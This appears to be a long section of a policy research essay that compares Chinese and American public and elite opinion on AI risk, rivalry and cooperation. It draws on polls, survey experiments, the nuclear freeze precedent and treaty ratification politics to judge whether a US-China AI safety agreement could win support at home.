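An AI agreement would need China as well as the United States, so it matters whether Chinese people mind American gains the way some Americans mind Chinese ones, and how they would react if their leaders accepted a limit on AI. Polls suggest that the Chinese public distrusts the United States but wants to cooperate with it, and worries less about AI than Americans do. But pollsters in China work under restrictions, and some respondents probably give whichever answer feels safe.

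### Students at Tsinghua and Peking University

In April 2024, Nick Corvino and Boshen Li surveyed 1,028 students, about half from Tsinghua University and half from Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities. They recruited through message boards open only to current students and paid participants 3 to 20 yuan. In *Survey* (2024), an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, they report that 35% supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, 43% opposed it, and 21% were neutral or unsure.

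An earlier Chinese survey by the Center for Long-Term AI, a research organisation in Beijing, found that 27% supported a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and 6% supported one on all large-model research. American support for a six-month pause in 2023 was between 51% and 61%. The students in the later survey are a poor match for the American public, though, and they answered a year after the American polls. The American pollsters also told respondents that technology leaders had called for the pause, while the students' question named no supporters.

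The most obvious reason for the students' reluctance is that few of them fear AI. Only 17% agreed that AI could eventually threaten the human race, and 80% expected it to do more good than harm. In an earlier YouGov poll, 44% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction.

Relative gains may also have influenced the students' views of the pause. The pause was to be worldwide, so American companies would not have carried on alone, but it would have frozen China's position while those companies led. If a student expected another year of development to bring China a gain of 6 and the United States 4, then under Grieco's formula carrying on is worth 6 + 2k to her and a pause is worth zero, so a larger k makes the pause less attractive. If she expected the United States to gain more, a larger k would make the pause more attractive. Corvino and Li did not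 ask which country the students expected to gain more.

Despite the opposition to a pause, 85% of the students wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI. When asked whether AI "will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", 61% disagreed and 26% agreed. This is fairly convincing evidence that most saw a need for cooperation, since people tend to agree with statements in polls. But students who expected AI to be unsafe with or without cooperation would also have disagreed, and nobody was asked what China should give up for safety.

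### AI worries in the wider public

A newer survey, reported in *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), suggests that the difference in worry goes beyond elite students. The polling firm Ipsos interviewed 1,000 people online in each of nine countries in January 2026. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so 4 is neutral.

| Statement | China | United States |
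|---|---|---|
| AI will drive significant economic expansion in my country | 5.36 | 4.68 |
| AI is likely to cause widespread job losses | 4.67 | 5.23 |
| We risk losing control over our lives as AI makes more decisions | 4.20 | 5.27 |
| Unchecked AI development could threaten humanity's existence | 4.89 | 5.59 |

Chinese respondents were more hopeful and less worried than Americans, but on average they still leaned towards seeing unchecked AI as a threat to humanity. They seem more anxious than the students, although the word "unchecked" makes the statement easier to agree with.

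Chinese respondents worry more about the United States than about AI. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University asked 2,000 people online in the summer of 2025 to rate threats to China. In CISS's *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), 60% rated strategic competition with the United States as a high or very high threat, 44% gave that rating to technological blockade and decoupling, and 30% to uncontrolled general or superintelligent AI. A Chinese leader who accepted limits on AI to prevent an accident would be acting on a danger that the public rates below American pressure.

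### Rivalry and cooperation

Two American organizations, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carter Center, polled 1,002 adults in mainland China by telephone between April and June 2025. In *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues report that 61% wanted a mix of friendly cooperation and limiting American power, 23% wanted mainly cooperation, and 15% wanted mainly to limit the United States. When the Council offered Americans a similar mixed option, 60% chose it.

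Opinion on leadership is more evenly divided. Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues report in *Chinese Public Divided on Whether Beijing Should Seek Shared Leadership* that 48% wanted China to share world leadership and 41% wanted it to dominate. The 7-point lead is within the margin of error of nearly 8 points, so the two groups could be equal in size. In the same poll, 77% agreed that China should be more willing to decide global problems through the United Nations, even if it sometimes had to compromise, which is a mild sacrifice.

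Americans may overestimate the Chinese wish to dominate. UC San Diego's *Parallel Survey 2020 Wave 1* (2020) included a true-or-false item for Americans on whether most people in China believe their country should dominate the world. Based on the 2025 figures, that statement is probably false, but only by a small margin.

Chinese opinion also responds quickly to events. Washington and Beijing announced a tariff truce on 12 May 2025, while the telephone interviews were under way. Support for mainly friendly cooperation rose from 18% before the announcement to 28% after it. People interviewed later may differ from those interviewed earlier, so the truce may not explain the whole rise.

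Respondents who thought China had the stronger economy were more inclined to limit American power (25%, compared with 15% of the whole sample), and those who thought the United States was stronger were more inclined to cooperate. If fear of falling behind drove these preferences, the pattern should be reversed. Perhaps people who think China is stronger also think it can withstand a confrontation. Similarly, in an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, a forecast of China overtaking the United States made Chinese respondents less willing to trade with the United States.

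#### Accepting a cost

The closest Chinese evidence on willingness to accept economic harm comes from a survey of 2,506 adults that the Carter Center and Emory University ran between October 2025 and January 2026. The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* reports that 62% of respondents wanted their government to retaliate if the United States started a trade war, even if that harmed China's economy. By comparison, 34% of Americans would cut trade with China even if consumers paid more.

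The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the Chinese question was about responding to an American attack, while the American one was about reducing trade without a stated provocation. Many people who would not start a trade war would support retaliating in one. In the CISS survey, 85% supported countermeasures against American tariffs, and the most common reason was national dignity, ahead of protecting industry and gaining leverage in negotiations. Someone can care about national dignity and still have a k of zero. Respondents may also have expected the cost to be small, since fewer than one in ten thought China was losing more from the trade war than the United States was.

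The Carter Center also asked how China should respond to continued American limits on chip exports. Forty percent chose to restrict exports of rare earths, the metals that many electronics need, and 35% chose to invest more in China's own chip industry. The researchers suggest that frustration led more people to choose harming the United States over advancing China. Restricting rare earths resembles policy C, where a country accepts a loss to inflict a larger one. But China's restrictions had put pressure on Washington in 2025, so many respondents may have seen them as the quickest way to regain access to American chips, which would be an ordinary absolute gain.

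Few Chinese people seem to feel cheated by how the gains from trade have been divided. In the CISS survey, nearly half said that China and the United States had benefited equally since China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, 32% said China had benefited more, and 9% said the United States had. These answers don't show that they would tolerate a larger American gain, because most don't think there has been one.

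Chinese respondents do resent American policy. About 79% told CISS that the United States is trying to contain China's development. The Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity* reports that 73% called the United States a threat to China's national security, up from 61% in a smaller survey the previous summer. But it also reports that 68% saw technological innovation as a common interest of the two countries, and 71% said the same of global security. A Chinese leader could therefore defend joint AI rules at home more easily than rules that looked like another American attempt at containment.

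### What a poll in China can measure

Foreign organisations are not allowed to run surveys in China themselves and have to hire a licensed Chinese firm. The Carter Center and Emory used a local company's panel of respondents, and the Chicago Council limited its telephone poll to foreign policy to avoid sensitive domestic subjects. Online panels also miss many people who rarely use the internet, which is a particular problem for questions about technology.

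Self-censorship is harder to deal with. Corvino and Li's survey was anonymous, but to be paid, students had to give their ID on WeChat, a messaging and payment app. The two political questions were about regulation and cooperation with the United States, and the answers to both matched the government's position. This doesn't prove that the students were dishonest, since most Americans want AI regulated too. The Chinese government still approves of talks on AI. According to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), the two countries' leaders agreed in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue. As long as the government supports cooperation, polls can't easily distinguish people who want it from people who are repeating the official position.

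A list experiment can reduce the problem. Researchers show half of the respondents three harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same three plus a sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.3, about 50% agree with the sensitive statement, yet no individual has revealed an opinion on it. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used this method in China and reported in 2024 that support for the Communist Party was between 50% and 70%, compared with over 90% when they asked directly.

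The Chinese polls on AI and the United States asked their questions directly, so some people may have hidden their views. This bias is probably smaller than for questions about the party, and the nearly even split over world leadership suggests that people were not all giving one approved answer. A list experiment, in which people report only how many statements they agree with, could include the statement that China should accept limits on its AI in exchange for American limits. It would need a large sample, because these counts give a much less precise estimate than direct questions.

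Even sincere opinions depend on what people have read. CISS randomly assigned its respondents to read a positive, negative or neutral news report about trade between China and the United States, or no report, and then asked them to rate the United States out of 100.

| News report | Average rating of the United States |
|---|---|
| None | 41 |
| Positive | 48 |
| Neutral | 50 |
| Negative | 35 |

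Neutral news raised the rating as much as positive news did, perhaps because the news people usually see is negative. A government with so much control over the media could probably use it to win support for an agreement or turn people against one. Yawei Liu, an adviser at the Carter Center, said in The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war* (2026) that this is a public "we actually don't know much about".

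### Trust in the major powers and military AI

Respondents in the nine-country survey also rated how much they trusted the United States, China and Russia to behave responsibly in the world, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). They used another 7-point scale to rate how appropriate six military uses of AI were, ranging from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention.

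| Country | Trust in the US | Trust in China | Six military uses of AI, average | Destroying enemy units without human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 3.22 | 6.17 | 5.39 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 4.02 | 2.85 | 5.30 | 5.06 |
| United States | 4.64 | 2.90 | 4.88 | 4.31 |
| Spain | 3.07 | 3.59 | 5.15 | 4.87 |
| Italy | 3.01 | 3.14 | 5.00 | 4.65 |
| France | 2.76 | 2.51 | 4.97 | 4.42 |
| Germany | 2.61 | 2.59 | 4.83 | 4.15 |
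| Finland | 2.92 | 2.80 | 4.79 | 4.22 |
| United Kingdom | 2.92 | 2.67 | 4.61 | 3.89 |

Chinese respondents rated the United States higher than respondents in any of the six European countries did, although all six are American allies. Chinese answers are hard to interpret, however. Respondents rated their own country 6.17, for example, and either pride or caution would produce that rating.

On average, people in every country leaned towards accepting military AI, and the fully autonomous weapon was the least popular use everywhere. Small differences between countries mean little, since Jungherr and colleagues found that the average of the six uses is not strictly comparable across countries. Translation from the original German also complicates comparison, and one statement in the questionnaire, that AI will help parties manipulate voters, makes little sense in a one-party state.

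Jungherr and colleagues found no link between distrust of China and support for military AI in any of the nine countries, including Taiwan and the United States. This is evidence against the idea that rivalry with China drives that support. Distrust of Russia was associated with slightly more support in Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, so Europeans who think about a rival's weapons may be thinking of Russia.

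People who saw greater risks in AI were also slightly more favourable to its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them expect other countries to build such systems anyway and don't want their own to be defenceless. This fits Gallup's finding that Americans become more favourable to autonomous weapons once they hear that other countries have them. Alternatively, respondents who consider AI powerful may rate both its risks and its military uses highly.

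No question in the survey had respondents choose between a larger gain for their own country and a smaller gain that keeps a rival behind, say which country they wanted to lead in AI, or say whether they would accept limits if other countries did. The closest item is a statement that the country needs a strong military to achieve anything in international politics. Chinese respondents agreed with it more than Americans did (5.72 to 5.17), but people can want a strong military for safety as well as for superiority.

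### Allies and common rules

Germans have similarly low trust in Washington and Beijing, and Spaniards trust Beijing more than Washington. This is a reason to doubt that allied publics would make sacrifices to keep the United States ahead, but the evidence is indirect. A German may expect both powers to behave badly and still much prefer to depend on American AI, because the United States helps defend Germany.

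In Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment, respondents in Britain and Germany, both US allies, preferred international AI regulation to national regulation, as did respondents in Brazil, India and South Africa. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference.

The Chinese preference for national rules is surprising because, in the nine-country survey, Chinese respondents agreed more than respondents in any other country that international rules and cooperation help to secure peace (5.81 out of 7). They may like cooperation in principle but still want Beijing to control a technology they see as vital to growth. In the conjoint, Chinese respondents favoured safety over innovation only slightly, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.072), although their support for regulating AI in general was among the highest of the seven countries.

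Chinese respondents' reactions to the United States in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment suggest that Americans are not alone in caring about relative gains. But neither that study nor Mutz and Lee's in Canada named a rival and varied only the size of its gain, as Yeung and Quek did with Americans. Repeating Yeung and Quek's design in China, with the United States as the partner, would show whether Chinese people object to a larger American gain as much as Americans object to a larger Chinese one. Respondents would have less reason to hide their views than in a poll about the party, because the scenarios concern trade and household welfare.

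## What officials, experts and AI company staff prefer

Officials, legislators and AI executives would have to negotiate and carry out any limit on AI. Few surveys cover them, and much of what is known about their views on China and AI comes from policy documents, interviews and open letters. Public statements come from people who chose to make them, usually to persuade a particular audience, so they are weaker evidence of what a whole group prefers than a survey that asks everyone in its sample the same question.

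### Leaders and the public on the same question

The Chicago Council on Global Affairs has surveyed foreign-policy "opinion leaders" alongside the public since the 1970s. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) describes these leaders as coming from government agencies, Congress, universities, think tanks, the media and interest groups. Many of them would never take part in a decision about a treaty, though they advise or criticise the people who do.

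In the summer of 2020, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2021) asked 755 leaders and 2,111 members of the public whether the United States should cooperate and engage with China or work to limit the growth of its power.

| Group | Engage with China | Limit China's power |
|---|---|---|
| Republican leaders | 12% | 88% |
| Republican public | 33% | 64% |
| Independent leaders | 47% | 53% |
| Independent public | 47% | 49% |
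| Democratic leaders | 56% | 44% |
| Democratic public | 60% | 36% |

Three or four percent of the public chose neither option, whereas the leaders' answers add up to 100%. Excluding those people, 66% of the Republican public and about 38% of the Democratic public wanted to limit China. The share was therefore about 22 points higher among Republican leaders than among the Republican public, and about 6 points higher among Democratic leaders than among the Democratic public. Independent leaders hardly differed from the independent public.

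*Divisions on US-China Policy*, a Chicago Council on Global Affairs report on the same surveys, reports that 85% of Republican leaders and 67% of the Republican public called China's rise a critical threat. Among Democratic leaders, 45% called it critical and 51% called it important but not critical.

An average for all leaders would depend heavily on the sample's party mix. If half were Republicans and half Democrats, 66% would want to limit China. If 60% were Democrats, 20% Republicans and 20% independents, 55% would. Headlines about what "experts" think of China should therefore include the party breakdown.

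The question also doesn't mention what the US would give up, so the answers can't show that Republican leaders have a larger k. A leader may want to limit China because she thinks the US would lose little by doing so, or because she thinks a stronger China would attack Taiwan.

The leaders' answers are old, too. In a later survey, run by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the University of Texas from August to October 2024, Republican experts were still far more likely than others to see China as a critical threat, and more likely to say that trade with China weakens national security. The public has since moved towards engagement, but there seems to be no comparable survey showing whether leaders have done the same.

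No published survey seems to have asked members of Congress, national-security officials or AI company staff to choose between AI safety and a lead over China.

### Do elites care more, or know more?

Republican leaders may be more hawkish than their voters because they mind China's gains more, or because they know or believe things about China that voters don't. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer has made the broadest comparison of how elites and ordinary people respond to the same information, using 162 results from experiments on both groups.

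Guntermann and Lenz (2022) summarise and test Kertzer's findings in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*. Elites and the public reacted significantly differently in 39 of the 162 comparisons, or in 19 (12%) after a correction for the false alarms that come with running many tests.

Kertzer also compared elite and public answers to 1,504 foreign-policy questions asked between 1975 and 2018. The correlation between them ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 depending on the year, and rose to between 0.76 and 0.90 when he adjusted for demographic differences. This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from those differences, such as elites being older and better educated. If so, an official and a voter with similar backgrounds would probably have a similar k.

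Guntermann and Lenz mostly confirmed the findings but doubted how much the experiments could show. After setting aside 23 results they considered placebos, non-political or otherwise unsuitable, they found that only 28 of the remaining 139 treatments had a significant effect on the public, and only 30 on elites. If an experiment moves neither group, the similarity between them is weak evidence of how either would respond to information that mattered to them.

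Where the treatment moved the public, 43% of the comparisons differed significantly between the groups after the correction, and where it moved elites, 63% did. These percentages are probably too high, because selecting experiments with strong reactions also selects those where chance exaggerated the reaction. Guntermann and Lenz warn that the numbers are too small for strong conclusions.

Small elite samples make it easy to miss real differences between elites and the public. Suppose 250 officials and 1,000 members of the public each read one of two versions of a trade deal, and in one version China gains more. The experiment could reliably detect a difference between the two groups' reactions only if that difference were at least about 20 percentage points. In the 2018 trade experiment by Yeung and Quek, learning that China would gain more cut the share of Americans who supported a win-win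 deal by 10.7 points. If the public reacted the same way here, support among officials would have to fall by about 31 points, almost three times as much, for the experiment to reliably detect the difference.

The high correlations don't rule out a difference either. They show that policies more popular with the public also tend to be more popular with elites, which could be true even if elites were 10 points more hawkish on every question.

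In a paired experiment in 2018, Kertzer, Busby and their colleagues asked 588 opinion leaders and 1,000 members of the public whether the US should send troops to push out an invading army. Half of each group read that NATO supported the intervention, and half that NATO opposed it. NATO's support clearly made both groups more favourable, and the size of the effect did not differ significantly between them. This is some evidence that elites process such information much as other people do, but the scenario concerned allies and military force, and no paired experiment seems to have varied how much China gains.

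It is also hard to tell who is better informed. Adjusting for education does not account for what someone has read about Chinese AI companies, and an official's information may be wrong. Intelligence staff, for example, may overestimate threats because they spend their days reading about them.

### What leaders think voters would pay

Elites also misjudge public opinion. Kertzer and colleagues asked opinion leaders to guess how many Americans held certain views, using 24 questions from surveys between 2004 and 2024. The leaders' average guesses had almost no correlation with the public's actual answers (0.06). They consistently thought the public was more inward-looking than it was, and they underestimated the popularity of internationalist policies whether they supported or opposed those policies themselves.

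A 2022 question about "friendshoring" bears most directly on the cost of competing with China. Friendshoring means routing supply chains through allied countries even if consumers pay more. Almost all the leaders (97%) overestimated public opposition to it, because they assumed that voters would put their own bills first. The public's willingness to cut trade with China at a cost to consumers has fallen sharply since 2021, so the leaders' estimates may be more accurate now.

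These misjudgements affect how to read officials' public statements, because a politician who expects voters to resist higher prices may avoid asking for them even if she would accept them herself.

### What the Biden and Trump administrations said

In a January 2025 account of the Biden administration's thinking on AI, the news site Axios wrote that "every background conversation we had with President Biden's high command came back to China". It added that officials had calculated every move to keep China from getting ahead in AI, and that nothing else mattered to them. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, quotes the account.

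The quoted passage is the reporters' summary of private conversations in the Biden administration's last days, when officials had a reason to present their record as tough on China. It names nobody, though people sometimes attribute the account to Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser.

The Biden administration's executive order on AI also fits badly with the claim that only China mattered. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and David Sacks, then his AI adviser, said that it had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". If Sacks was right, Biden's team had accepted some risk to the US lead for the sake of other goals. The team may instead have thought that the rules would do little to hinder American companies.

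Transformer reports that several ideas became popular among US policymakers in those years, including that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, would arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate for good. An official who believed this could have a k of zero and still want to win the race, because they would expect coming second to leave Americans much worse off in absolute terms.

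Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by stating that "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". It proposes removing regulatory barriers, building AI infrastructure faster and discouraging states from regulating AI. But the administration's idea of winning differs from Biden's. Sacks says winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", and he has argued that Chinese AI should run on American chips so that China has less reason to develop its own chips.

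This argument doesn't depend on how much someone minds China's gains. Suppose selling chips brings the United States a gain of 2 and China a gain of 3. Under Grieco's formula, the sale is worth 2 − k. If China gains nothing without the chips, refusing is worth zero, and anyone with a k above 2 should refuse. If China would build its own chips and gain 2 anyway, refusing is worth −2k, and selling is better whatever k is. Two officials who both talk about beating China can want opposite chip policies because they disagree about what Chinese companies would do without American chips.

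Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference when the plan came out. She told Transformer that one Chinese participant thought the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. This is a single second-hand remark, but it describes a plausible harm from race language that polls of Americans would not detect.

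### Experts and AI company staff in their own words

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts' public statements into three views. Under the "dominance" doctrine, whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everybody else. Under the "extinction" doctrine, humanity will lose control of superintelligent AI, whoever builds it. Under the "replacement" doctrine, AI will take over much human work without giving any country permanent supremacy.

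The doctrines imply different attitudes to China mainly because they describe different consequences of winning. If the winner loses control of its own AI, winning is worthless, and even someone with a large k should prefer a joint halt. If the winner rules the world, coming second is a catastrophe for Americans, so even someone with a k of zero should want the lead.

Some people who want the US or its allies to lead in AI also want an agreement with China later. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that once the US is clearly going to win, it should promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed that allied democracies race ahead and then offer other countries access to AI's economic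 benefits if they become liberal democracies. Both want their own side to set the terms, but not to make China poorer.

Amadori and colleagues collected quotations, so their work shows that these views exist but not how common they are. They also note that many experts hedge between the doctrines.

By contrast, more than 1,100 AI company employees supported restraint by signing the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. Their view deserves some weight because restraint usually goes against their employers' commercial interest, whereas executives who ask for fewer rules benefit from getting them.

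But the number of signatures doesn't show what share of staff agree. If the companies employed 20,000 people between them (an invented figure), 1,100 signers would be 5.5% of staff, and the rest would include people who disagreed, people who agreed but feared for their jobs, and people who never saw the letter. A signature also doesn't show what the signer would want if China refused to slow down, or whether they would accept a smaller American lead in exchange for safety. An anonymous survey of 500 randomly chosen employees would measure staff opinion better than a letter with thousands of signatures.

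### Did companies promote the race?

Transformer argues that AI companies have pushed the story of a race with China to win government contracts and avoid regulation. Its earliest example is from 2017, when, according to the New Yorker, OpenAI's Sam Altman warned intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" to argue for billions in federal money. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch.

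In 2024, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that a California bill on AI safety testing would let China take the lead. In its comments on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and linked every proposal to China.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He quotes OpenAI's warning of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and similar language from Google. He thinks the belief persists because companies prefer freedom to accountability and politicians prefer simple stories.

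The examples are good evidence that companies have used the rivalry, but weaker evidence that they created it. Transformer itself dates American fears to the Chinese government's 2017 plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. It traces Biden's chip controls partly to officials and researchers who worried about AGI, including people from RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington. (Transformer's main funder also paid for work at both organisations, as the article discloses.)

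The companies also disagree with each other. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, while the chipmaker Nvidia says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each position suits the company's business, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who want them. Lobbying therefore seems to explain which policies people attach to the rivalry with China better than it explains the rivalry itself.

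RAND's ratings show that concern is widespread among ordinary Americans. It could come from company advertising, politicians or China's own conduct, but no survey has separated these sources.

#### How far the rivalry is real

Abiri accepts that AI raises real national-security problems, and he cites figures that show strong Chinese competition. The performance gap between the leading American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, according to data published in 2025. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI.

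It is less clear that the Chinese government is racing for AGI. Transformer notes that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. The government has not moved to pool the country's computing power for one large effort. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

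Published plans can't rule out a secret programme, and Beijing could change course quickly. The American plan also measures success largely by how widely the world adopts American technology, so the two governments may be competing for markets more than for AGI.

The main policy disagreement is about whether a lead would last. Abiri argues that because rivals catch up quickly, it is foolish to give up lasting safety for an advantage of a few months. Those who believe dominance is possible reply that AI will eventually do most AI research itself, and that any lead at that point will keep growing. The gap narrowed in 2024 and 2025, but this does not refute their view, because AI could not yet do most AI research.

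Under the invented payoffs from the discussion of race and caution, a person with a k of 3 should race if the risk of disaster is below 11.5%. If she expects China to catch up within months and gain as much as the United States, her limit falls to 1.8%, the same as for someone who doesn't care about relative gains, because there is no lasting American lead to count. An official who is willing to run a large risk for the lead may therefore be unusually competitive, or may just believe that the lead would be permanent.

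### A survey that would measure it

No published survey seems to measure how much officials, experts or AI company staff would give up to keep China behind in AI. A useful survey would have them and a sample of the public make the choice proposed earlier for voters, between an American lead in AI and larger income gains with the two countries level.

The survey should also tell half of each group that China would catch up within six months, and the other half that the lead would last for decades. If officials and the public disagreed in general but gave similar answers after reading the same facts, their disagreement would probably be due to differences in information. If they still disagreed, that would be better evidence that officials care more about relative gains.

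Researchers would need to draw names from complete lists, such as staff directories, so they could report how many people refused. They would also need to promise anonymity, particularly to company staff. It is possible to recruit officials. For example, Anton Peez of Goethe University Frankfurt ran a paired experiment on Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine with 253 US executive staffers.

With 250 officials and 1,000 members of the public, the survey could reliably detect a 10-point gap between the groups' overall answers. Detecting a 10-point difference in how much the facts about the lead changed each group's answers would take about 1,000 officials and 4,000 members of the public. The Chicago Council reached only 755 leaders of all kinds in 2020.

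## Whether public opinion makes safety cooperation politically possible

An official who wants an AI agreement with China also has to get it accepted at home. Many voters take their view of it from their own party's leaders. Public support leads to an agreement only if enough voters care about the issue when they vote, politicians fear losing seats over it, and those with the power to approve the agreement vote for it. A large majority in a poll often changes nothing because any of these conditions can fail.

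### A deal has to win twice

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game. A leader bargains with a foreign government and, at the same time, with legislators, interest groups and voters at home. Putnam called the deals that would win approval at home a country's "win-set". Two countries can agree only on a deal in both win-sets.

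Concern about relative gains shrinks the win-set, the range of agreements that could win approval at home. Suppose an agreement gives the United States 4 − x and China 4 + x, and without it both get zero. Under Grieco's formula, an American accepts if 4 − x − 2kx is at least zero, where k measures how much they mind China gaining more. So x can't be larger than 4/(1 + 2k), a limit that falls as k rises.

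The approval rule also matters, because a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote. Suppose the 51st most willing senator has a k of 1/2 and the 67th has a k of 1. A simple majority would accept a deal that gives the United States 2 and China 6, but a two-thirds majority would accept no split worse for the United States than 2.67 to 5.33. Every senator would accept an equal split unless they expected the United States to win a race without a deal.

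Putnam pointed out that a small win-set, meaning that few agreements could be ratified at home, can also help a negotiator, who can refuse a concession by saying that the Senate would reject it. The risk is that no agreement is left that both sides could ratify.

A president can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, but the next president can drop it just as easily. Ordinary laws usually need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so a minority of senators can block AI rules that most voters want.

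### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s is a useful historical test because it proposed mutual restraint to a public that distrusted the Soviet Union. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with checks on compliance. In November 1982, nine states held statewide votes on a freeze, and it passed in all but Arizona.

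Gallup's polls from 1982 to 1984 found that 70% or more supported a verifiable nuclear freeze. A CBS News/New York Times poll in May 1982 found a similar share in favour, then asked the same people about specific conditions. Only about three in ten supported a freeze that would leave the Soviet Union somewhat stronger, and even fewer supported one that would let either side cheat undetected. A freeze that would leave the two sides about equal was more popular than the original proposal.

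These answers show how much people cared about equality and cheating, but not what a campaign against the freeze would have achieved. The pollsters told respondents to suppose that the Soviet Union would gain or that cheating would go undetected. In a real campaign, opponents would have had to convince voters that either was true, while supporters argued the opposite.

Daniel Yankelovich and John Doble reported in *The Public Mood* (1984) that about six in ten Americans favoured a unilateral six-month halt to nuclear weapons development to see whether the Soviet Union would follow, even if it might get somewhat ahead. People may have accepted this risk because a short trial limits what a rival can gain by cheating.

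Ronald Reagan opposed the nuclear freeze. His administration argued that it would lock in a Soviet advantage and remove Moscow's reason to negotiate, and in March 1983 he called it "a very dangerous fraud". In May 1982 he had instead proposed deep cuts in both countries' missile warheads, and talks began the next month. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argues that the freeze movement helped push the administration into those talks.

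Congress never imposed a nuclear freeze. The House rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202 in August 1982 and passed a weakened one in May 1983, which the Senate set aside. In 1984 Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze. If 70% of voters wanted a freeze and 59% voted for Reagan, at least 29% did both, which is about half of his voters. These voters cared more about something else or trusted Reagan to handle the Russians.

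Three years later Reagan signed a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev that eliminated a whole class of missiles. It also let each side inspect the other's sites, which people had said they wanted. The Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5. The movement's proposal had failed, but the public's wish for arms control had probably made it politically risky for Reagan to offer nothing. Gorbachev's arrival in 1985 mattered at least as much as public opinion.

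### Who can afford to be conciliatory

Reagan could sign such a treaty without looking weak. In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks used a series of survey experiments with Americans to test whether hawks generally have this advantage. Respondents read about a president with a record as either a hawk or a dove, who either did or did not make a conciliatory move towards a rival country. Conciliation served hawks better than doves, whether the effort succeeded or failed. People had more confidence in a peace offer from a hawk, and they saw a hawk who made one as a moderate.

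Dovish presidents also seem to have to offer the Senate more. In *The Ratification Premium* (2018), Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz argue that presidents often have to win votes for arms control by spending more on other weapons, and that dovish presidents have to spend more than hawkish ones. To win approval of a 2010 treaty with Russia, for example, Barack Obama promised heavy spending on modernising the American nuclear arsenal.

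By this logic, Donald Trump could win support for an AI agreement with China more easily than a Democrat. Republicans in Congress would find it awkward to attack their own president's deal, and many Democrats want limits on AI anyway. A Democratic president proposing the same terms would be accused of letting China win. However, the experiments concerned ordinary diplomacy, and nobody seems to have tested whether support for an AI agreement depends on which party's leader proposes it.

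Most Republicans support stricter government regulation of AI, even though Trump has repeatedly told his voters that limits would let China get ahead. A Reuters/Ipsos poll from October 2026 of 4,506 adults, including 3,526 registered voters, found support among 61% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats (CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*). Among all registered voters, 57% said his administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough or at all, and 54% said the same of Congress. A third of Republicans shared this view of the administration.

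About 4 in 10 Americans trust neither party on AI, the Los Angeles Times reports, and only about half of the people who identify with a party think it is the better one on the issue. Voters who trust neither party may be unusually open to new arguments for or against a safety agreement.

### Alex Bores and the super PACs

In November 2025, Leading the Future chose its first target, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress. He had co-written the RAISE Act, which sets safety standards for AI developers. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its large donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

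The group's case for light regulation relied partly on China. In *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Weigel (2025) quotes the group's spokesman, Josh Vlasto, who listed the jobs and cures that AI could bring and asked who people would rather have in control: "The United States or China?" Weigel thought the attack had helped Bores at first by making a little-known candidate famous.

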